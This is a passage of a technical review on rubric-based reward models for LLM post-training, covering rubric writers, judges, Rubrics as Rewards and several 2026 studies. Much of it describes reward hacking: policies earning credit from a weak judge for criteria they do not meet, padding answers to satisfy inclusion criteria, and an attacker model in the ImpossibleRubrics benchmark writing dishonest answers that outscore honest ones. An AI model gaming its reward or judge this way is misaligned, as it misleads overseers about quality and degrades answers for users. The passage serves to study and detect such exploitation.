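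### Training the writer and the judge in turn

Rubric-RM trains its two models by imitation, with no feedback from how either model uses the other's output. Rubric-ARM, the system in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, starts with similar imitation training and then trains both models with GRPO.

The rubric writer and the judge take turns training over three rounds. While the judge trains, the writer stays frozen and supplies one stored rubric per comparison. The judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a format reward for explaining its finding on every criterion before it decides. Then the judge stays frozen while the writer trains, and a rubric gets a reward of 1 if the judge reaches the correct verdict with it.

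The researchers treat the rubric as a hidden variable. The data contain people's choices but no rubrics that explain them. In symbols,

P(label | x, y₁, y₂) = Σᵣ π(r | x) · P(label | x, y₁, y₂, r)

where x is the question, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and π(r | x) is the probability that the writer produces rubric r. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for such problems, alternates between estimating the hidden variable and fitting the rest of the model to that estimate. The writer's turn roughly corresponds to the estimating step and the judge's turn to the fitting step. The match is loose, because the standard method would use the answers and the label to estimate the rubric, whereas the writer sees only the question.

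The equation works for any text r that helps the judge predict the label, so the r that most helps a particular judge may not describe people's reasons for their choices. Those who preferred the short sourdough answer, for example, may have had no rubric in mind.

Why train the judge before the writer? The researchers' argument is about noise. The variance of the writer's training signal is

E[a(r)(1 − a(r)) · ‖u(r)‖²] + Var(a(r) · u(r))

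where u(r) is the direction in which the writer's parameters would have to move to make rubric r more likely. The first term comes from luck in the verdict, and the second from differences between rubrics. When the judge trains on a fixed rubric, the second term vanishes. The proof that the writer's signal is noisier also assumes that the writer's gradients aren't much smaller than the judge's, which seems reasonable but isn't guaranteed.

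The experiments support the order. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on the same ten tests as Rubric-RM, but 72.4 when the writer trained first.

In one example of what a rubric written in advance can do, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. One answer discusses armed conflict, and the other calls a thumb war a harmless pastime. Of two judges that work without a separate rubric, one produced confused reasoning and no decision, and the other preferred the answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's rubric writer, which had not read the misleading answer, made its first hard rule that the answer must address whether a thumb war is violence, and its judge chose correctly.

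### Scoring one answer at a time

Rubric-ARM's judge compares two answers at a time. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn for pointwise scoring. The judge reads one answer and marks each criterion true or false, and a formula takes the weighted average of the marks.

True-or-false marks produce many ties, so the formula uses the judge's confidence instead. For each criterion, it takes the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". Suppose both sourdough answers pass two equally weighted criteria, but the judge gives "true" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 for Answer A and only 0.60 and 0.70 for Answer B. True-or-false marks would give both answers full credit, while the confidence scores average 0.85 for A and 0.30 for B.

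Preference data show which answer is better but not what score each should get. To train the judge without target scores, the developers have it score each answer several times and compare each score with the other answer's average. If the rejected answer averages 0.5, a score of 0.7 for the preferred answer gets a reward of 1, and a score of 0.4 gets 0. The model that writes the rubric gets a reward of 1 when its rubric ranks the preferred answer higher, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics.

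The system averaged 73.1 on the ten tests and 75.6 with five votes. Without reinforcement learning it averaged 69.3, and an untrained Qwen3-8B scoring answers in the same pointwise way averaged 57.3. Jiang and colleagues call their system the best of its kind, but they don't compare it with Rubric-ARM, which scored 74.8.

The confidence scores were useful on InfoBench, but less clearly so on IFBench. On InfoBench, true-or-false marks tied in 140 of 488 comparisons. Confidence scores settled 98 of these ties correctly, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, confidence scores settled 68 of 115 ties correctly, about the same as the 67 for random numbers. But random numbers turned many more correct verdicts into wrong ones, so the confidence scores weren't just noise.

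A formula also makes the verdict follow the rubric, even when the rubric is poor. Jiang and colleagues describe a rival system, RIFL, that judged two answers about the difference between birding and bird watching. Its rubric contained mostly surface criteria, such as conciseness and a neutral tone. The judge identified one answer as inaccurate, but that answer still won because it met most of the other criteria.

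### Rubrics from the question alone

In ReVeR, neither the rubric writer nor the model that teaches it sees any answers. Liu and Wang have DeepSeek-V4-Flash reason about what the user wants, which requirements are binding, and how an answer could look relevant but still fail. It then writes hard rules and principles. They prompt it to drop any criterion that good answers of different kinds couldn't all satisfy, and to leave the correct answer out of the rubric unless the user supplied it.

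The same model then judges the preferred and rejected answers separately. Liu and Wang keep the example if the preferred answer scores higher, which happened for 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. The teacher's input doesn't include the preference labels, so it can't write a rubric to suit a known winner. They then train two 4-billion-parameter models on the kept examples, one to write rubrics and one to judge.

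ReVeR's judge can run up to three short Python programs per answer. In one example, the request required the letter p to appear at least 15 times, and ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote nearly the same rule for it. ReVeR's judge counted 16 in Answer A and 13 in Answer B, and chose A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge, which can only read the answers, chose B every time. It found that only B met the rule when the answers were in one order, and that both failed but B came closer when the order was reversed. It may simply count badly, but it may also have preferred B for some other reason, since its verdict stayed the same when its findings changed.

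#### Accuracy up, fidelity down

After this imitation stage, Liu and Wang trained only the writer with reinforcement learning. A rubric earned a reward of 1 if the frozen judge scored the preferred answer higher, and 0 for a tie or a reversal. They then measured how often the judge picked the preferred answer on eleven tests. Separately, they used RubricBench to measure how well the rubrics matched the experts' criteria, with no judge involved.

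| System | Accuracy | F1 with expert rubrics, chat | F1 with expert rubrics, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 63.9 | 22.8 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3 | 23.6 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR, imitation only | 68.1 | 32.1 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR, writer trained by reinforcement | 69.1 | 27.0 | 38.1 |

Writing rubrics from the question alone made them more similar to the experts' rubrics than learning from pairs of answers did. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by one point but undid part of that improvement in similarity. With five judgments per answer, the accuracy gain shrank to 0.3 points.

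The lost criteria included explicit requirements, such as writing the whole answer in Spanish. New ones often named general qualities. On chat questions, the share of criteria containing "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, and the share containing "organized" rose from 1.2% to 3.9%. Criteria also shared fewer words with the question. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward for verdicts can make rubrics more generic, at least when a separate model writes them.

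The scoring rule helps explain the shift away from hard rules. A tie earns nothing, while picking an answer at random earns 0.5 on average. When two answers satisfy the same number of hard rules, a graded principle can therefore raise the writer's expected reward even if it favours one of them at random. Hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5% of the criteria for instruction-following questions, and ties fell from 4.1% to 1.4%. The judge was right in 77.1% of the comparisons that hard rules decided, but in only 46.5% of those that principles decided. Ties were already rare, so avoiding them may not fully explain the shift.

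Some of the lost fidelity may be harmless. For the question "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The retrained writer's rubric required an answer organised clearly enough to follow without specialised knowledge, which the strict matching rule did not count as a match. But omitting the user's request for Spanish is a serious error.

The RubricBench question about saving 120,000 for 30 years shows that a rubric can lead to the right verdict even when it lacks a necessary criterion. The experts' rubric required the answer to ask for the interest rate, but the rubric from ReVeR's imitation-trained writer also accepted an answer that stated its assumptions instead. The verdict was still right because the answer that assumed 3% had miscalculated the total as $336,960.71 instead of $291,271.50. With correct arithmetic, that answer would have satisfied both hard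 rules, and the verdict would have depended on the principles. Rubric-ARM's writer produced a worse rubric, which required the answer to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although the user had mentioned no annual amount. With that rubric, the judge chose the miscalculated answer in every run.

### Rubrics that suit one judge

A model that learns to write rubrics by training against a single judge may learn what influences that judge in particular. Experimenters can test for this by giving the same rubrics to a different judge.

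In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B model to alternate between answering questions and writing rubrics, while a frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge scored the answers. Each rubric's reward was weighted 70% on the gap between the judge's scores for the better and worse answers and 30% on correct formatting. No people labelled which answers were better. One of the methods used instead was to treat the model's recent answers as better than its earlier ones.

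They then gave the trained model's rubrics to three judges not used in training and compared the results with those from an untrained Qwen3-8B's rubrics.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, untrained writer | RewardBench 2, trained writer | JudgeBench, untrained writer | JudgeBench, trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2 | 46.0 | 36.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 62.4 | 49.3 | 63.4 |
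| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5 | 43.9 | 37.9 | 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 35.8 |

The rubrics helped the larger Qwen judge even more than the one used in training, so they weren't tailored to a single judge. But their benefit on RewardBench 2 was mostly limited to the Qwen family. OLMo's gain of 3.4 points came entirely from one of six categories, "Ties", which covers questions with several equally good answers. Its average over the other five fell slightly, from 42.1 to 41.2.

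OLMo being a weaker judge doesn't easily explain its small gain on RewardBench 2, since it did about as well there as Qwen3-8B with the untrained writer's rubrics. On JudgeBench it started well behind Qwen3-8B, at 37.9 against 49.3, so weakness may be part of the reason there. The writer may also have learned wording and kinds of checks that suit Qwen models. But Mistral's large gain on JudgeBench suggests that model family isn't the whole explanation, and three new judges are too few to be sure.

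Li and colleagues also trained the rubric writer against five small judges at once. They report that this consistently beat training against one judge, but their results are more mixed. With OLMo judging RewardBench 2, two of the three versions scored 38.3 and 39.5, below the untrained writer's 40.5. The third scored 45.1. Its reward combined the share of judges that chose the better answer with a measure of how much the judges agreed. Rewarding agreement may therefore help, but adding judges isn't enough.

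EVOLM's rubrics became more specific during training, the opposite of what happened in ReVeR. The share of criteria consisting only of a short label fell from 21.9% with the untrained writer to 0.3% after training, and the share containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one mathematics rubric, a single criterion carried 80% of the weight and stated that the maximum area was 144. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge can look for that number even though it can't reliably check a proof.

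In both systems, the writer apparently learned to write rubrics that suited its judge and reward. EVOLM's small judge needed concrete things to look for, and the reward grew with the score gap. ReVeR's judge could already run programs, and its writer lost reward on every tie. A writer that puts the number 144 in a rubric has to solve the problem first, and if it makes a mistake, a judge that follows the rubric will reject correct answers.

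### Which ablations show the judge using the rubric

| System | What changed | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVOLM with Qwen3-8B judge | Better-trained rubric writer | 39.7 | 62.4 |
| ReVeR | Writer trained by reinforcement | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemini judge in *OpenRubrics* | Rubric added | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | Format reward added | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | Length penalty added | 72.3 | 73.1 |

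The EVOLM result is the strongest evidence. The judge and the test questions stayed the same and only the rubrics changed, so the 22.7-point gain means the rubrics changed many verdicts. Some rubrics contain expected answers, so part of the gain may come from the rubric-writing model solving the questions rather than from the criteria it sets.

ReVeR also kept its judge fixed, but a net gain of one point is a poor measure of how many verdicts changed. Adding rubrics to the Gemini judge changed both the content and the amount of text, so that gain is weaker evidence.

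Rubric-ARM uses a format reward to make the judge discuss every criterion, and credits this reward with better adherence to the rubric. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the test of precise instructions, where the score rose from 25.6 to 41.9, as would be expected if the judge had been skipping requirements. But with five votes, the average gain shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7, so the format reward may partly have made single judgments less erratic. RUBRIC-ARROW's length penalty shows that shorter rubrics work slightly better, which could be true whether the judge uses the rubric or is distracted by a long one.

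A reversal test would be more direct, and easy to run on these judges because they already receive rubrics as inputs.

### Is separation worth it?

Systems with a separate rubric model compare well on accuracy with RM-R1, whose judges write their rubrics and verdicts in one pass. RM-R1's two 32-billion-parameter judges averaged 73.3 and 74.0 on the ten tests, slightly below Rubric-ARM's pair of 8-billion-parameter models. On Liu and Wang's eleven tests, they averaged 63.8 and 65.6, against 69.1 for ReVeR. But the systems differ in their base models and training data, and both sets of tests lean towards instruction following, where hard rules are most useful. On ordinary chat, RM-R1's larger judges scored 95.3, against 85.4 for ReVeR.

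The argument against using a separate model to write the rubric is that it can't anticipate every way the answers might fail if it hasn't seen them, and a judge that always follows the rubric can't correct a bad one. *C2* addresses the second problem by letting the judge reject a rubric, but the judge may then reject any rubric that conflicts with its own assessment.

Even when the rubric writer can't see the answers, its criteria can still favour one of them. If the people who labelled the training data tended to prefer long answers, the writer can learn to make detail a criterion in every rubric, which would favour the long sourdough answer. This bias would be harder to spot in any one judgment because it would come from the whole dataset instead of a single comparison.

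Using a separate model to write the rubric still seems worthwhile, mainly because developers can test and correct the rubrics separately from the judge. Liu and Wang could measure the loss of fidelity without running a judge, and a developer could use a similar measurement in training. For example, the developer could reduce the rubric-writing model's reward whenever its rubric left out an explicit requirement of the question, such as answering in Spanish. Another model could check this without knowing which answer people preferred.

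## Using generated rubrics to train other models

Developers generate rubrics mostly to train other models on the resulting scores. A rubric has to be more reliable for this than for ranking finished answers. A faulty criterion gets a few comparisons wrong on a benchmark, but during training the policy samples many thousands of answers, and GRPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including any that score well only because of the faulty criterion.

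### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, July 2025), from the data company Scale AI, describes the basic method. A language model takes a question and a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The policy writes 16 answers to the question, a judge scores them by the rubric, and GRPO updates the policy. The rubric is written without access to the policy's answers and stays the same throughout training.

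The training data consisted of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with a generated rubric. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, close to the minimum. Qwen2.5-7B was the model being trained, and GPT-4o-mini judged its responses.

With explicit aggregation, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that answer y to question x meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. In the first version of the paper, essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.8. An answer receives a pitfall's weight if it avoids the pitfall.

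One of the published rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis. In the reference answer, the calculated requirement is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because rapid overcorrection is risky.

A full-dose answer might do the calculation, cite the patient's readings, and say that severe acidosis needs cautious treatment, but still recommend all 780. A cautious answer might recommend 150 and explain why, but skip the calculation.

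| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation before noting the safer dose | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's readings | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
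| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight earned, out of 5.2 | | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Reward | | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The full-dose answer wins, although its advice could seriously harm the patient. The score is computed from the findings, so the two can't disagree as they did in DeepSeek-GRM's cryptocurrency judgment.

But the judge still has discretion over each criterion. The full-dose answer shows the calculation but never notes a safer dose, so a strict judge would fail it on the fourth criterion. Its reward would then drop to 2.0/5.2, or 0.38, and the cautious answer would win. Lowering the weight of important criteria from 0.7 to 0.4 would also make the cautious answer win, even with the lenient judge.

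With implicit aggregation, the judge gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can give a low rating to an answer that recommends five times the safe dose, however many criteria the answer meets. It can also ignore the rubric, and a developer would have no critique to check because the prompt calls for only the number.

### Implicit aggregation did better

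Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with several kinds of reward and tested them on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Reward | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Judge's rating, given the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| One generic rubric for all questions, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 |
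| o3-mini's rubrics, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| o3-mini's rubrics, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o's rubrics, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o's rubrics, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

Implicit aggregation scored 5.5 and 2.2 points higher in medicine and 5.3 and 6.3 points higher in science. The science scores are noisy, with standard deviations of about 2 to 5 points between runs. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge balances the criteria for each question better than fixed weights can.

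A judge with only the reference answer did about as well as a judge with a rubric. The rubrics are based on the reference answers and repeat facts from them, such as a dose of 150, so they may help mainly by telling the judge the right answer. In a separate experiment, rubrics that o3-mini wrote with the reference answers led to a score of 35.9, compared with 32.4 for rubrics it wrote without them.

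The judge also seems to make little use of the importance labels. With implicit aggregation, the policy scored 37.2 when the rubrics had labels. Without them, it scored 37.6 in the first version of the paper and 38.8 in a later one. The content of the criteria mattered much more. With a generic rubric asking for correct, complete, concise and helpful answers, the policy scored only 29.0. A generic rubric is therefore a poor substitute for criteria written for the question, at least when those criteria come from a good reference answer.

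### The random-reward control

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's scores can rise even when its reward is spurious. An improvement after training on rubrics therefore doesn't prove that the criteria helped.

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this. One model solves a maths problem, then reads its solution and writes criteria for the reasoning. One criterion penalises listing cases by hand instead of using a formula. A separate, frozen model checks which criteria each solution meets.

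In the main test, the policy earned reward only for meeting the criteria, not directly for correct answers, and its accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose steadily. When the researchers replaced the rubric scores with random numbers between 0 and 1, accuracy didn't improve, and it dropped suddenly after about 200 steps.

The rubric scores therefore carry useful information, but some of it comes from the answer key. The method uses a criterion only if it is "valid", meaning that the correlation between meeting it and getting the right answer exceeds 0.2 across the sampled solutions. A policy that learns to meet these criteria is partly learning, indirectly, from the correct answers.

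The filter also lets through many irrelevant criteria. The researchers sampled eight solutions per problem. If four are correct and four meet an irrelevant criterion, the correlation exceeds 0.2 whenever at least three of the correct ones meet it. By chance, that happens in 17 of 70 cases, or about 24%.

A stricter control would keep the filter but use criteria written for a different problem. Accuracy would rise as much if the filter explained the gain, and less if the content of the criteria did.

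The full method rewards the model for correct answers, good reasoning, and the share of its criteria that turn out to be valid. Averaged over seven tests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.3 with this method and 46.9 when trained on correct answers alone. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 42.9 and 42.1. During training, the criteria also became more strongly correlated with correct answers, which didn't happen without the reward for validity. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on questions whose answers can't be checked, which are the ones that most need rubrics.

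### Exploiting the judge

Reward hacking means earning more reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. A policy trained with a rubric can do this either by getting credit for criteria it doesn't meet or by meeting the criteria with a bad answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, studied the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with generated rubrics and explicit aggregation. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rechecked the answers but did not influence training.

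Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and measured what share of that credit, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Judge used in training | New credit rejected, medicine | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

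By the end of training, most of the new credit the weaker judge gave was false. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker judge just as much.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 of these mistakes and sorted the explanations. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In 29%, the answer covered a related topic or idea but not the specific claim. For the sourdough question, an answer that only named the cause of the smell might get full credit for "names the cause and gives a feeding schedule".

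The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also stayed much the same throughout training. The policy apparently got better at using the same few tricks rather than discovering new ones.

Checking every criterion with a panel of three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In each run, the measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weaker judge, the measure stopped improving at roughly the same time as the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising.

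Real judges can have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore give a judge known biases. This lets them see when the training reward and answer quality begin to diverge, and compare how easily a policy discovers and exploits each bias.

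### Exploiting the rubric

A better judge doesn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

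The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including specific content. Criteria that an answer can meet by containing some fact, disclaimer or formatting carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true, or that ruled something out, carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but can't anticipate every way in which an answer might be wrong, misleading or bloated. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and exclusion criteria it met fell slightly. The answers got longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

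For the sourdough question, a policy trained this way might add flour types, storage temperatures and a warning about mould to its feeding schedule. Each addition could raise the response's score, but the user would have trouble finding the instruction they need.

This evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained each policy only once. The judges without rubrics are also AI models with their own biases. AI judges often favour long answers, but that bias would have helped the trained policy, so it can't explain why these judges preferred the original.

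Here the scores follow from the criteria, but the answers get worse because the criteria are incomplete. Rubrics written by people also favor inclusion criteria, though less strongly than generated ones do. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, inclusion criteria carry 76.1% of the weight.

### ImpossibleRubrics

Developers would like to find such gaps before training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tests generated rubrics on questions that have no honest, definite answer. Each of its 169 tasks contains a small set of documents and a question that calls for a firm conclusion the documents don't support. An honest answer has to point this out. Each task also has a certificate listing the claims an answer may and may not make.

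One task asked for a single probability, to one decimal place, that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no trials of whether it prevents infection. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant zero probability. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents didn't support any figure scored 36.

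The test runs in four steps. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku scores that answer and a prepared honest one by the rubric. Finally, Claude Opus checks the first answer against the certificate. The attack succeeds if

J(a*; r) ≥ J(a₀; r), and a* violates the certificate

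where J is the score under rubric r, a* is the attacker's answer, and a₀ is the honest one.

Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 tasks, and the attack succeeded on 8% to 26% of the tasks. The table gives some of these results and the results for 45 especially hard tasks.

| Source of the rubrics | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
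| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Rubrics faithful to the certificates | Not tested | 0% |

The hard tasks are those where the attack had already succeeded against at least two of three reference generators, so high rates are expected. When the researchers sampled new rubrics, Haiku's rate fell from 98% to 82%.

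The result of 0 out of 45 is also less surprising because those rubrics follow the same certificates that Claude Opus uses to detect violations, so an answer that breaks the certificate should lose points. But the result shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks, so the generated rubrics could have been better.

Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly larger than chance would explain, and it was the largest of three comparisons.

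The percentages depend heavily on the model that checks for violations. One test compared three checkers on the same attacking answers, scores and 45 rubrics. The attack counted as successful 15 times with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 34 times with GPT-5.6-sol, and 30 times with Gemini-3.8-flash. The true rates could therefore be much higher than 8% to 26%.

The attacker is also given the rubric, while a policy is usually given only the question and has to find the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error. The benchmark therefore shows how exploitable a rubric is, but a policy in training might miss some of the weaknesses the attacker finds, or find others.

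### Rubrics that change with the policy

If the rubric stays fixed during training, the policy can learn to exploit the rubric's weaknesses. The rubric can also stop being useful, because once all the answers to a question meet every criterion, they get the same reward and GRPO has no differences to learn from.

One simple remedy is to leave out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). According to *RubricArmor* (2026), which instead repairs rubrics before training, the policy then never trains on the same rubric twice. Random omission might discourage a policy from relying on one badly written criterion. But it can't supply a missing criterion, so it seems unlikely to fix a rubric that never penalises false or irrelevant claims.

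*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer along with the policy. Both use the same base model, but each has its own small set of trainable weights. At every step, the policy writes several answers to a question and the rubric writer produces several rubrics. A judge scores every answer against every rubric, so four answers and four rubrics give 16 scores. Each answer's reward is its average score over the rubrics.

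A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- the standard deviation of the scores it gives the answers
- how much its criteria differ in meaning from each other
- its similarity to a rubric that physicians wrote for the question
- how much the answers improve, by the physicians' rubric, when the policy revises them using the generated one

The first part pushes the rubric writer to find new differences as the policy improves. A rubric that scores four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gets about 0.22 for this part, while one that scores them all 0.8 gets 0. On its own, this part would also reward irrelevant criteria, since checking for a joke, for example, could separate the sourdough answers very well. The two parts that use the physicians' rubrics should discourage such criteria.

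Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations. They tested a 4-billion-parameter policy on difficult HealthBench conversations, the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and FollowBench, a test of following instructions.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | Other medical questions | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Physicians' fixed rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
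| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Training with changing rubrics led to scores 8.9 points higher on HealthBench Hard than training with physicians' fixed rubrics, even though physicians' rubrics determine the scores on that test. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gap was 3.9 points. The best rubrics for judging finished answers may not be the best for training, where they also have to tell apart the answers the policy currently writes.

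A frozen rubric writer also beat the physicians' rubrics, though by less than the full system, so training the rubric writer explains only part of the gain. Ding and colleagues suggest that a policy learns more easily from rubrics written by the same base model. They ran each experiment only once. They also used the same judge for training and evaluation, so the policy may also have learned what that judge scores highly.

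The last row shows the risk of running the system without an outside standard. This version uses the generated rubric itself to measure how much revising an answer improves it. A rubric that required some arbitrary phrase could then earn a high reward, because the policy would add the phrase and its score would rise. The policy improved on HealthBench but became much worse than the original model on the other two tests. The cause could be reward hacking or overfitting to one kind of medical question.

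On RubricBench's hard pairs, the trained rubric writer's rubrics led to the right choice 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Criteria checked by a program

Developers can also use programs instead of a judge to check some criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei do this for questions about images. If a criterion has a definite target, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the target. The same model judges the remaining criteria. Programs could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train and test this model.

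The researchers also withhold the target from this model when it extracts a value, because it might copy the target instead of reading the answer. They never give it the image either, because it might work out the right answer itself and credit the policy with it.

They tested these precautions on 1,000 normal answers and 1,000 deliberately flawed ones. The table shows how accurately each set-up scored the normal answers and how often it gave undeserved credit to two kinds of flawed answer.

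| Set-up | Accuracy, normal answers | False credit, no final answer | False credit, adversarial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Model can also see the image and targets | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

All three set-ups perform about equally well on normal answers. A developer who tested only those would conclude that the program was unnecessary, even though the judge is easier to fool without it. Training rewards a policy for finding answers that fool the judge, so false credit on unusual answers matters more than the small difference in accuracy. Even with the program, 18% of the adversarial checks gave false credit, partly because a language model still has to extract the value.

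Yu and colleagues also change how the criteria combine. An answer gets zero reward if it clearly fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more, however well it does on minor criteria. This would stop the dangerous bicarbonate answer from winning, but the cautious answer would also get zero because it skips the essential calculation, so the policy would get no signal to prefer the safe dose. The strict rule makes it even more important that the rubric writer labels the right criteria as essential.

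The method scored higher on average over 15 benchmarks than training only on whether the final answer was correct, with 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4 and 78.2 against 77.4 on three sets of training data. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates the results of both methods. The two methods also differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the programs contributed.

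A program can check a criterion only if someone has written it and it gives a definite value to compare. It can check whether an answer recommends 150 milliequivalents, but not whether a long answer buries that advice among irrelevant or misleading claims. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on rubrics from frontier models, and that training the policy does not improve those rubrics.
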